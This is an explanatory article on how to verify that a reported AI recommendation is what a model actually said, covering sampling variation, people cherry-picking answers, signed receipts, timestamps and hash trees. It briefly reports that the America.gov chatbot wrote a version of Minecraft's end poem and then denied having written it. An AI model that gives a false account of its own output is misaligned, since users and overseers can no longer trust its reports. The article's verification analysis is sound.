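# Verifying that reported AI recommendations are what the model actually said

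## The path from a model's answer to a decision

Verifying a reported AI recommendation means checking that a particular AI model gave a particular answer, using evidence that does not depend on the honesty of the person reporting it. Officials now consult language models, which write text in reply to written requests, about real decisions. *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer, cites a Gallup figure that more than 40% of US public-sector employees used AI tools for work in 2025. *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, from the law firm Burr & Forman, reports that US Special Operations Command has told bidders for one contract that it may use AI to summarise their proposals and identify strengths and weaknesses, with staff making the final decisions. People who did not consult the model themselves usually hear its advice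 second-hand and have only the word of the person reporting it. Cryptography and record-keeping offer several ways to give them evidence they can check.

Suppose a city has two bids, A and B, to resurface its roads. A purchasing officer uploads both to a tool that a contractor built for the city and asks which offers better value. The tool sends the question to a language model, which writes a two-page answer ending with "I recommend bid A." The officer tells a manager, "The AI recommends A." The manager puts that in a briefing for the mayor, who awards the contract. The two-page answer has been reduced to one sentence, and nobody above the officer has seen the original.

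### Five pairs of hands

The provider is the company that runs the model and returns its answers. The contractor is the operator, the organisation that builds a tool on the provider's model and sets the model's instructions, called the system prompt. The model receives the system prompt before the user's question, and the user usually never sees it.

| Who | What they can see | What they could change |
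|---|---|---|
| Provider | The system prompt, question and documents as they arrive; the answer as it leaves | Which model runs, its settings, the answer |
| Operator | Its own system prompt, the officer's question and uploads, the answer | The system prompt, what the tool passes on, the answer on the officer's screen |
| Officer | The question, the uploaded bids, the answer on screen | The wording, the documents, the number of attempts, the report to the manager |
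| Manager | The officer's report, perhaps a screenshot | The briefing |
| Mayor | The briefing | The public account of the decision |

The operator can alter the exchange without the provider or the officer noticing. If the tool shortens long documents and drops bid B's maintenance schedule, both the request the provider receives and the answer the officer reads still look complete. Some arrangements add another company to the chain. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for government use in Dutch, accessed commercial models through the City of Amsterdam's own deployments on the Azure cloud instead of the vendors' public services. In such a set-up, the cloud host counts as the provider because it runs the model, and the company that trained the model may have no copy of the exchange.

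A dispute over a US Army contract shows how hard it can be to reconstruct the path to a decision afterwards. The Army compared bids for support services at White Sands Missile Range. An evaluation board listed the bids' strengths and weaknesses, and a single official, the source selection authority, chose the winner. The losing bidder, TRAX, protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's ruling, *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), lists TRAX's price as about $420 million and the price of the winner, Southwest Range Services, as about $449 million. The official judged the winner's technical strengths worth the extra $29.4 million. The Army conceded that it had marked one weakness against TRAX by mistake, but GAO found that the mistake had not hurt TRAX's chances and denied the protest.

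TRAX then sued, blaming the mistaken weakness on an AI hallucination (fluent text with no basis in fact) that nobody on the board checked, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). The Army declined to comment on the litigation. According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, the Army maintains that the deciding official did not use AI to evaluate proposals. TRAX replies that the official adopted the board's findings, and that the Army "refused to say" whether the board used AI. These are a losing bidder's allegations, and the board may have used no AI. But if TRAX describes the record correctly, it doesn't show whether the board did. TRAX suspects that an AI made judgements the Army attributes to its staff, whereas the city's officer attributes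 a judgement to an AI, but the same kind of record would resolve both cases.

A record often exists in the user's own account, and the user decides how much of it to hand over. Steven Hsieh, a reporter for Transformer, sent more than 150 public records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions behind local laws. Some refused, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, exported all 1,974 sessions in his ChatGPT history. They showed that the chatbot had written and edited most of a data-centre ordinance that the council passed 3–0. Before the vote, one council member had praised the work and said, "I don't know who put it together." A full export gives the sender much less choice than screenshots do over what the reader sees, but it still comes from the person it concerns, and an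 ordinary file need not show any trace of an edit.

### Why the same question can produce different answers

If the mayor has doubts and the officer asks the tool again, an answer of B would not prove that the first report was false. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) describes the probabilities as deterministic and the sampled tokens as random.

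If a model assigned a probability of 0.7 to "A" and 0.3 to "B" after the words "I recommend bid", about three in ten officers asking the identical question would get B. An officer who wanted B and asked five times would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting it at least once. Real answers usually give reasons before the recommendation, so two runs can diverge well before either reaches one.

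Many services have a temperature setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, the software should always pick the most likely one. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), answers still vary because of rounding in the arithmetic, differences in hardware and the way servers batch requests from many users.

How much this matters to the city depends on how close the bids are. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the city's situation. Two OpenAI models each compared 29 pairs of texts, 50 times per pair, and on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority verdict for the same pair. The rate varied widely between pairs. For each model, eight to ten pairs never produced a dissenting verdict, while another eight produced one more than a fifth of the time. Yagubyan chose texts of nearly equal quality, which makes reversals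 more likely, and shuffled their order, so position may explain some of the reversals. The models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, are also old by now.

Newer systems' answers still vary, however. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, repeating each of 200 questions 50 times per service and country. Two answers to the same question named a different item first 32% of the time. Because the study tested each service as a whole, it could not separate the effects of random sampling from those of changes in web search or in which model handled the request. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (Żatuchin, 2026) compared results with and without web search. Across six identical runs, the top product recommendation changed on four of six questions with web search on, and also on four with it switched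 off. The sample is small, but web search can hardly explain all of the variation.

Repeated runs help distinguish a firm preference from a marginal one. In seven out of ten of the combinations that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested, one item led clearly, and eight runs were almost always enough to identify it. Where the top two were close, even 25 runs identified the more frequent one only about 60% of the time. A mayor who is told only that "the AI recommends A" can't know whether the model chose A in ten runs out of ten or in six.

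Apart from chance, the answer depends on everything the model receives along with the question. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) includes a system prompt meant to reduce bias, with directions to give every option equal attention wherever it appears and not to overweight brand names. An operator could just as easily add a line favouring suppliers with a long record in the region, which would tilt the comparison towards the incumbent, and the officer would see only the verdict. Even when Yagubyan reworded the comparison instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. *CreditAudit* (2026) tests for this sensitivity by running models under system prompts of equivalent meaning and grading them on how much their results fluctuate.

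The order of the options can also matter. GPT-4o-mini preferred whichever text came first on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 pairs, while GPT-4.1-mini showed no clear preference for either position. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, reversed nearly half of its decisive choices when Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, swapped the positions of two options. Those choices concerned qualities that a future AI system might have, and Yazan had turned the model's reasoning off, so the rate for bids could be much lower. Still, one bid has to come first, and in the city's case a line of code in the contractor's tool may determine which one.

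Even the language of the question can change which options a model recommends. Żatuchin asked ChatGPT from Oslo about accounting software for freelancers. The local product Fiken appeared in all six runs in Norwegian but in one run in English, where it was listed among global brands. Language had no such effect for project management software, so its influence is hard to predict from one type of product to another. Recommendations can also differ between models, and the words "the AI" don't identify which one was used. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never listed it.

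A record of only the answer leaves out much of what produced it. The session record is the full exchange: system prompt, user messages, attached documents, answers, model version, settings and time. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition argues in *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) that when governments use chatbots, the public is entitled to know the human prompts too, because they help determine what the chatbot produces.

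### Hashes, keys and signatures

A session record is good evidence only if its reader can tell that nobody has altered it. The simplest tool for this is a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that changes if any part of the data changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the letter "A" into a string of 64 characters beginning 559aead0, and "B" into one beginning df7e70e5. A two-page answer also produces 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody has found a practical way to create two different texts with the same hash.

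A hash alone gives the manager little protection, because an officer who edits the answer can compute a new hash in under a second and send both. The manager needs a digital signature, which the officer cannot forge. It is a code made with a private key that anyone can check with the matching public key. The provider generates the two keys, which are mathematically related numbers, then publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. To sign an answer, the provider's software hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. To check the signature, the manager's software hashes the answer as received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash.

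In a toy example of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the answer "I recommend bid A" has the hash 4.

1. The provider raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
2. The manager raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. It matches the hash of the answer, so the check succeeds.
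3. Now the officer changes "A" to "B" before forwarding the answer. The altered text has a different hash, say 5. The manager's calculation on the signature still gives 4, and the check fails.

To pass off the altered answer, the officer would need the signature that matches 5, which is 14, and computing it requires the private key. With numbers this small, anyone could find the signature by trial and error. But real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to derive the private key from the public one.

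The check covers the exact text that the provider signed. The officer's remark that "the AI recommends A" is not signed, so the manager needs the signed answer itself. The manager also needs the provider's genuine public key from a source other than the officer. Otherwise, the officer could forge an answer, sign it with their own private key, and supply the matching public key. Anyone who stole the provider's private key could sign any text as the provider. Signing only the answer would not stop someone from misreporting the question, so a receipt binds the answer to its session record.

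### Origin, fairness and correctness

Even with a valid signature, the mayor can ask whether the model made the recommendation, whether the question was fair, and whether the answer was right. Technical proof can address the first question and part of the second.

A complete record of a model's responses would settle whether it gave a reported recommendation. Song and Shahabi base their theory on such a record, a ledger of every prompt and response that the provider can add to but not delete from. Anyone with access to the ledger could check whether a given text came from the provider's model. They concede that such access is unrealistic in practice. Signatures, logs and watermarks (statistical patterns in a model's word choices) each supply some of what the ledger would.

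Records can help people judge fairness, but they can't settle it. The session record could show the mayor that the system prompt favoured incumbents, or that a page of bid B never reached the model. A log of all sessions could show that the officer asked five times. People would still have to decide for themselves whether "better value" was the right thing to ask about, and whether a preference for experienced suppliers is a bias or a sensible policy.

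None of these methods checks whether an answer is correct. A stable answer can be wrong, as Busch-Geertsema and colleagues caution, and so can a signed one. If TRAX is right that a model invented a weakness in TRAX's proposal, a signature on that text would have passed every check. The court would know where the claim came from, but someone would still have had to read the proposal to discover that the claim was false.

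## Stating the claim to be proved and who might falsify it

When the officer says "The AI recommends A," the statement contains at least seven claims, though the manager hears only one. Each claim can be false while the others are true.

| Claim | How it could be false in the city's case |
|---|---|
| The answer contained these exact words | The officer changed "B" to "A" in the last line |
| This version of this model wrote it | The contractor's tool sent the question to a cheaper model |
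| The model was answering this prompt | The officer asked why A was better value, not which bid was |
| The model had these documents | Bid B arrived without its maintenance schedule |
| The model answered at this time | The answer dates from before bidder B cut its price |
| Nobody withheld a contrary answer | Four earlier attempts favoured B |
| The report summarises the answer fairly | The model preferred A only if the city could accept a later start, and the officer left that out |

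One receipt can cover the words, model version, prompt, documents and time of a single exchange, but not other exchanges that the officer never mentioned. It also can't show that a summary is fair, though a manager who has the full answer can check the summary against it in a few minutes.

People easily lose track of the model version, even when they have no reason to hide it. Many services accept a general name such as "latest", which the vendor points at a new version whenever it releases one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a comparison of automated graders, requested one model under the name jev-latest and did not log which version answered in its main runs. The log from a separate test on the same day showed version 1.13.0 for all 2,250 requests. The same version very likely handled the main runs, but that is an inference. A purchasing officer who types a question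 into a contractor's tool will usually have even less evidence of which version answered.

A complete record of one answer doesn't prove that the model would give it again. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) found such variation in leading models' analyses of customer feedback. The officer's sentence to the manager used the present tense, so it described a tendency to recommend A rather than the single event that "the model recommended A" would describe.

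### Who gains from a false report

Six kinds of people or companies could make the mayor believe something false about the model's advice.

| Who | Possible motive | Means | Claim affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | To embarrass the city or the provider | Forges a screenshot of a chat that never took place | Exact words |
| Staff member who edits | To get a favoured bidder past the manager | Changes the text before forwarding it | Exact words |
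| Staff member who reports selectively | The same, at less risk | Asks several times or in several ways, and passes on one answer | No contrary answer withheld |
| Operator | To favour a supplier, please a client or avoid controversy | Changes the system prompt, trims documents, or filters answers | Prompt, documents or exact words |
| Provider or reseller | To save computing costs | Serves a different or degraded model under the requested name | Model version |
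| Person denying a genuine answer | To escape blame for ignoring advice, or for following it | Says that the answer is a fake | None, but a true claim looks false |

The outsider has the least access, but anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot without sending the model a question. A staff member who edits a real answer runs a greater risk of being caught, since the original may survive in the tool's history or the provider's records. Selective reporting avoids that risk because the manager receives only the model's actual words.

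Signatures do not protect against whoever holds the key. If the contractor signs the answers that its tool displays, it can rewrite an answer and still give it a valid signature. A signature from the provider would expose the rewriting, because the text on the officer's screen would no longer match it. But it would not expose a biased system prompt, because the provider did receive that prompt and the model did answer it. Every check would succeed, and somebody would have to read the prompt to notice the bias.

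Model substitution happens further up the supply chain. A reseller buys access to a provider's models and sells it on, which adds another company that could swap in a cheaper model. The officer would still see a fluent two-page answer, and finding out which model wrote it takes separate tests.

Someone may also falsely deny that the model made a recommendation. Suppose the model recommended bidder B, the officer passed that on, and the manager awarded the contract to A anyway. When B complains, the manager could say that the officer invented the answer, which is more believable if chats are easy to forge. A provider's signature on the answer protects the honest officer by showing that it came from the model.

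Asking a chatbot to confirm what it wrote does not verify it, because the chatbot's statement about its earlier answers is also generated text. Dent (2026), in *US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist*, reports that the chatbot on America.gov, a federal website, would write its own version of the poem that ends the video game Minecraft and then deny having done so.

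### Asking until the answer is A

Selective reporting needs no technical skill. Suppose a model recommends A in 10% of runs and B in the other 90%, and an officer who wants A runs it 20 separate times. The chance that none of the runs recommends A is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the officer has about an 88% chance of getting A at least once. On average, 2 runs will recommend A and 18 will recommend B. All 20 answers are authentic, so the officer could send the manager only a recommendation for A, with a valid receipt attached.

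If the model recommends A in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of getting A at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of runs that recommend A | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so each must start in a fresh chat. If a service stores an answer and gives it to the next person who asks, the officer's plan won't work until the stored copy expires.

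The harm to the mayor is that a genuine answer loses nearly all its value as evidence if the officer could keep asking until it appeared. The mayor might start out thinking it equally likely that the model picks A in 90% of runs or in only 10%. If the officer asked once and got A, the probability that the model favours A rises from 50% to 90%. But if the officer was prepared to ask up to 20 times and stop at the first A, an A was almost certain to turn up when the model favours A, and 88% likely when it doesn't. The probability then rises only to about 53%, even though the manager would receive the same text in both cases.

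Whether a model gives a minority answer as often as one time in ten depends on the question. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions about computer security and privacy to five models, ten times each. It counted a model's answers to a question as consistent if the ten responses supported one another more than they conflicted. GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97% of questions, Claude 4.7 on 92% and Qwen 3, the least consistent, on 90%. These results suggest that, for most questions, a model has an answer it usually gives. They don't measure how often an officer could find a dissenting answer, because a question could pass the test despite a stray one. Even good answers sometimes conflicted. Asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 said in one run that HTTPS guarantees two things and in another that it guarantees only one.

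Asking the model repeatedly until it gives the wanted answer is much more likely to work on close calls. In the same-day test of jev-latest, the model judged a set of chemistry answers five times, and only about 3% of its verdicts changed. Every change was on an answer for which the model had estimated a probability close to 50% of meeting the criterion. An officer choosing between two evenly matched bids faces a similarly close call, but one who wants a recommendation for a plainly worse bid could ask many times without getting it.

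But the officer can also reword the question. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) found that rewording a request for product recommendations changed the results more than repeating it did. Switching models gives the officer still more chances. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that researchers who use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels could support virtually any desired conclusion by choosing among models and prompts. The paper calls its estimates conservative because it tried only a limited number of combinations. Comparing bids is a different task from labelling texts, but the officer has the same freedom to choose models and prompts.

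Some people who do this may not see it as cheating. *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch, 2025) compares the practice with p-hacking, in which a scientist tries different statistical analyses until a result looks significant, and warns that researchers may unintentionally adjust their prompts towards a hypothesis. The city's officer might sincerely think that the first answer overlooked bid A's longer guarantee, add a sentence about the guarantee and ask again. After three such corrections for bid A and none for bid B, the model recommends A, and the officer reports what feels like the first properly informed answer.

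*Large Language Model Hacking* proposes that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report results from all of them. A city could likewise fix its prompt wording and number of runs before bids arrive, but it would still need a complete log to show that nobody made extra runs.

### America.gov in September 2026

The US government's new chatbot is a large-scale public example of how little an authentic answer can explain. President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to federal services. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's National Design Studio built the site and that the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies, runs it. Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok generate the answers, drawing on about 29,000 government websites.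 The government was therefore the operator, and the models came from two providers.

On 29 September, the Associated Press asked the America.gov chatbot about the 2020 election, which Trump falsely says was stolen. The chatbot replied that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. It also attributed recent global warming, which Trump has called a hoax, largely to human emissions. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked about the election again, the chatbot said that it couldn't answer "political questions".

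*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) describes how the US government's new chatbot gave different answers to the same question on 30 September. At about 9:15 in the morning, Avery Lotz of Axios asked it who had won in 2020, and it refused to answer: "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden had won. By the time the story appeared that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those from just after the launch. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), adds that on the same day the chatbot refused a question about election fraud but still contradicted Trump's claim about record inflation under Biden.

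AP dates the change to the 29th and AFP to the 30th. Both can be right, since each describes what particular people saw when they asked.

Nobody outside the project has established the cause. The White House told reporters that the site "will continue to be updated", which neither confirms nor denies that anyone changed its instructions. The GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the chatbot's guardrails, and no later explanation appears to be public. Fortune's headline on the AP story says that the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings.

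Several explanations fit at least some of the facts:

- **New instructions or filters.** Someone may have changed the system prompt or added a filter after the first embarrassing answers. The timing and the wording of the refusals make this plausible, and a later reversal could explain why the answers came back.
- **Chance.** David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Axios that such questions may sit right at the edge of what the model treats as too political, so that random variation tips the response either way.
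- **Two models.** Gemini and Grok may handle the same question differently.
- **Stored answers.** The site says that it may keep some responses for up to two hours, so a person could receive an answer generated before a change.
- **Wording.** Axios found that different phrasings sometimes got different responses.

More than one of these could have contributed. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an organisation that evaluates AI, told Axios that probability might explain the variation, but that the guardrails could also be steering answers towards what the president or the party wants.

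Suppose the site had signed every answer. On the 29th, Senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot of the chatbot's statement that Biden had won. Anyone who asked the same question the next morning to check it might have got a refusal and suspected a forgery. A signature would have ruled out forgery. But the refusal would have had a valid signature too, and together the signatures would have proved only that the service produced both texts. A new system prompt, random sampling, a switch from Gemini to Grok or a two-hour-old stored copy could each lead to the same words, with an equally valid signature.

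A receipt covering more of the session record would have narrowed the possible explanations. If it included the model's name and a hash of the system prompt, and both were identical for an answer and a refusal to the same question, neither a new prompt nor a change of model could explain the difference. If the hashes differed, the public would know that someone had changed the prompt, but not what changed, who ordered it or why. A separate filter that blocks answers after the model writes them might not affect either item. Finding the reason would still take the operator's internal records or testimony from the people who run the site.

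### Documented misreporting of AI advice

There are few well-documented cases of people misreporting what a chatbot told them, and the best known involve the public rather than officials. In May 2024, soon after Google began placing AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its US search results, screenshots of absurd answers spread across social media. Google said in a post about the episode, *AI Overviews*, that a very large number of the screenshots were fake. It said that dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression had never appeared, but accepted that other answers were real, including one about eating rocks. Android Authority reported the answer about rocks and a dangerous one about depression as though both were genuine.

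Readers had little way to tell which answers Google had actually shown. Google had an interest in disowning the worst ones, and outsiders had no access to its records. Google encouraged people to run the searches themselves, but it had made more than a dozen technical changes in response to the episode. If a search no longer produced a bad answer, that was weak evidence that Google had not shown it to someone a week earlier.

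The best-known accusation of selective reporting is OpenAI's against The New York Times, which sued the company in December 2023 over its use of the newspaper's articles. The complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing passages almost word for word (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI (2024) replied that the Times had either instructed the model to reproduce the text or "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts". This is one litigant's description of the other's evidence, and even if it is accurate, how much it matters depends on the claim. A single genuine output is enough to show that a model can reproduce an article, but showing that it usually does so requires knowing the number of attempts.

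A medical case shows how an honest report can be just as hard to check. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at hospital believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after reading in ChatGPT, he said, that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors thought that the answer had probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. They did not have the conversation and could only estimate from the dates whether he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide and gave no specific health warning. That makes his account more believable, but the doctors acknowledged that they would never know for certain what he had read.

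None of these cases involves an employee misleading a superior about a model's advice. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that such deception is rare, because a false report gives its recipient few signs that it is false. "The AI recommends A" sounds like ordinary model advice, and if the manager asks again and gets B, the officer can truthfully say that answers vary. Often there is no record to check. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that federal agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their exchanges with AI. If the officer asked 20 times on a personal phone, a search of the city's systems would not find the 18 answers that favoured B.

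## Signing the answer when it is produced

If the provider signs an answer as soon as its model finishes writing, any later change to the text will make the signature check fail. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) sets out a detailed design for this as an extension to the interfaces through which software sends requests to language models. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a simpler design in an Internet-Draft, a working document for the organisation that develops internet standards. Both use ordinary cryptography. The harder decisions are what to sign, who should sign it and how much of it the reader can see.

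### From session record to receipt

Producing and checking a full receipt takes six steps:

1. The provider's software writes the session record in one standard form, so that everyone who hashes it later starts from identical bytes.
2. It hashes the parts of the record, including the system prompt, question, documents and answer.
3. It signs the result together with the model version, settings and time.
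4. It sends a hash of the signed receipt to a time-stamping authority, an independent service that adds the time from its own clock and signs both.
5. It returns the receipt with the answer.
6. The manager's software recomputes the hashes from the record that the officer forwarded, then checks both signatures.

The first step matters because software can write the same record in many ways. Most model services exchange data as JSON, a text format made of named fields. Reordering the fields or adding spaces changes the hash but not the meaning. Guan's design puts the fields in a fixed order, strips the spacing and writes each number in only one way, so 1 and 1.0 give the same bytes. Flores signs the answer text exactly as the provider sent it and forbids any tidying before the check. In both designs, changing any character of the answer makes the check fail. The officer has to forward the original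 file, because pasting the answer into a word processor can turn straight quotation marks into curly ones, and the check would then fail even though every word is the same.

The standard form must also mark where each part ends. EigenAI, a small model service, signs its answers, and EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* describes the signed message as a network ID, model ID, prompt and output joined with no separators. Suppose an officer writes, "Which bid is better? B is cheaper but A is better." The model replies, "I agree." The officer could later present the first sentence as the whole prompt and the rest as the model's answer. The joined text would be the same, so the signature would still match if it covers nothing else. Flores prevents this kind of confusion by including the answer's length in the signed data.

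Chat services usually send an answer in small chunks as the model writes it, so someone between the service and the reader could cut it short. Guan's software hashes each chunk and combines the result with a running value: chainᵢ = hash(chainᵢ₋₁, Hᵢ), where Hᵢ is the hash of chunk *i*. The starting value comes from the request, and the provider signs the final value. If the answer ends with "choose B if the work can wait until May" and someone deletes that chunk, the final value computed from the remaining chunks won't match the signed one.

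The time in the receipt is only the provider's claim, so in the fourth step an outside authority timestamps the receipt. The authority receives only a hash, so it learns nothing about the bids. Its stamp proves that the receipt existed by the stamped time. To show that the answer is not older than claimed, the manager can give the officer a fresh random number, or nonce, to send with the question. Guan's receipts cover the nonce, so a receipt that includes it must have been made after the manager chose it.

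Whether the receipt reaches the officer depends on the contractor's tool. Guan places the receipt in an extra field of the response, and Flores places it in a header, which web software reads but doesn't normally display. A tool that shows the officer only the answer text would discard the receipt in either case. Guan lets the user's software mark the receipt as required, in which case a service that can't supply one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer. Flores lets a provider publish a promise to sign everything, which makes a missing signature suspicious.

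When the manager's software checks the receipt, it should look up the expected provider's public key, not the key of whichever signer the receipt names.

### A receipt for the road contract

A receipt for the officer's question might contain the fields below. The values are invented, and the hashes and signature are shortened.

| Field | Sample value | What the manager can check |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | provider.example | Whether this is a provider the city trusts |
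| Key | 2026-q4 | Which of the provider's public keys to use |
| Model | model-x-2026-10-14 | Which version the provider says answered |
| Settings | Temperature 1, web search off | Whether web results could have affected the answer |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:02:11 UTC | When the provider says it signed |
| Nonce | 9f3b71… | Whether the answer is newer than the manager's random number |
| Record hash | 4e07d1… | Whether the prompt, bids and answer match the originals |
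| Signature | b81c0a… | Whether the provider's key signed all the fields above |
| Timestamp | Authority's stamp, 14:02:13 UTC | Whether the receipt existed by that moment |

This set goes beyond either design. Flores's seal has no field for the prompt, while Guan's design leaves out the timestamping authority and makes no claim about which model ran. Flores includes the model's name, but warns that a provider can sign a false one and the seal will still be valid. The customer would at least have lasting evidence of what the provider claimed. Confirming that claim requires other evidence, such as a statement signed by the chip that ran the model.

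### Choosing the signer

| Signer | Whose alterations the signature exposes | Who can still mislead the mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Outsiders, the officer, and an operator that rewrites the answer | The provider, an operator that biases the prompt or trims documents, and an officer who reports selectively |
| Operator's gateway | Outsiders and the officer | The operator, the provider, and an officer who reports selectively |
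| Officer | Anyone who changes the report after the officer sends it | The officer, the operator and the provider |

The provider's signature rules out the most, but the provider doesn't see what happened before the request arrived. The contractor's gateway, the software that relays requests between the tool and the provider, handles the bids before the tool shortens them. Guan's design therefore lets a trusted intermediary sign a statement linking the request it received to the one it passed on, and the final receipt includes that statement. If the tool dropped bid B's maintenance schedule, the hashes of the two requests would differ, and the contractor would have signed a record of the change. The statement would not establish whether the change was reasonable. Intermediaries can sign similar statements about changes to the answer on its way back.

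An officer can sign any text, so the officer's signature is no evidence that a model wrote it. The signature still helps with accountability, because the officer could not later deny submitting the report and the manager could not change it undetected.

For a contract like this one, the city would do best to ask both the provider and the contractor for signatures. Selective reporting would still be possible, and only a complete log would reveal it.

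### Stolen and retired keys

In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant objects that OpenAI's models run on thousands of servers, some outsourced, so too many people could access a private signing key. The person who started the thread replies that a separate service could sign finished answers under much tighter access controls. This answers the objection well because the servers that run the model would never hold the key, though the signing service would have to keep up with every request.

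Providers also replace their keys from time to time, which limits how much a stolen one can sign. Flores lists each public key as current, rotating or retired. Retiring a key invalidates every signature made with it, including genuine ones, so Flores reserves that status for stolen keys. If a losing bidder sued the city in 2028, the officer's genuine receipt from 2026 might fail verification because somebody had stolen the key a month before the lawsuit. Continuing to accept the key's old signatures would be no safer, because the thief could put an old date on a new forgery.

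*AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, says its format can't tell the two apart. It suggests using outside witnesses or a record of signatures that nobody can rewrite. The timestamping authority is one such witness. A thief who takes the key in March 2028 can date a receipt December 2026, but cannot get the authority to stamp it with that date. The city could keep accepting receipts stamped before the theft and reject later ones, but someone would have to establish when the theft happened, which may be weeks before anyone noticed it.

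Timestamps also make it harder for a dishonest provider to disown an embarrassing old answer, and everything else signed with the same key, by falsely claiming that the key was stolen. The timestamping authority's key can be stolen too, so an archive that has to last for decades needs a fresh timestamp from time to time.

An attacker who cannot steal the private key may try to make the manager use a false public key. To prevent this, Flores proposes that the provider's internet domain point to an entry in a register signed by a separate registrar. An attacker would then need control of both the domain and the registrar. No such register is operating yet.

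### Revealing the answer but not the bids

The officer may not be allowed to forward the whole session record, because bids contain prices and methods that competitors would like to see. A hash tree solves this by combining the hashes of many pieces, two at a time, into a single hash called the root. The provider signs only the root, which would be the "record hash" in the sample receipt.

Suppose the provider's software divides the record into eight pieces: the system prompt (1), the question (2), bid A's technical proposal (3) and prices (4), bid B's technical proposal (5) and prices (6), and the answer's reasons (7) and recommendation (8). It hashes each piece to get H₁ to H₈, then hashes those in pairs to get H₁₂, H₃₄, H₅₆ and H₇₈. It hashes these four in pairs to get H₁₋₄ and H₅₋₈, then hashes those two together to get the root.

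To reveal the answer alone, the officer sends pieces 7 and 8 along with two hashes, H₅₆ and H₁₋₄. The manager's software then does the following:

1. It hashes the two pieces of the answer and combines the results into H₇₈.
2. It combines H₅₆ with H₇₈ to get H₅₋₈.
3. It combines H₁₋₄ with H₅₋₈ to get the root, and checks that the root matches the one the provider signed.

If the officer had changed a single letter of the answer, the last step would give a different root. The manager sees none of the bids. The method also works well for long records, because the officer needs to send only ten hashes for one piece out of 1,024.

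A plain hash can still leak a secret that is easy to guess. If bid B's price page is a standard form and the price lies somewhere between $1 million and $10 million, a competitor could fill in all nine million whole-dollar amounts, hash each page and look for a match. An ordinary laptop could do that in seconds. Guan gives the same warning about short or predictable requests and recommends adding a random number, called a nonce. In a hash tree, each piece needs its own nonce, which the provider's software adds before hashing and the officer discloses only with that piece. The reasons in the answer may also quote the prices. The officer could then reveal only the recommendation, but the report would be much less informative.

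Hiding the prompt is worse for the reader than hiding the bids. A manager who sees only pieces 7 and 8 knows the answer is genuine and complete, but doesn't know whether the officer asked which bid was better or asked for the best case for bid A, or whether the contractor told the model to favour local firms. The officer should reveal pieces 1 and 2 whenever possible. If the system prompt is a trade secret in the contractor's view, the contractor could show it to an auditor, who would check it against H₁ and report on its contents.

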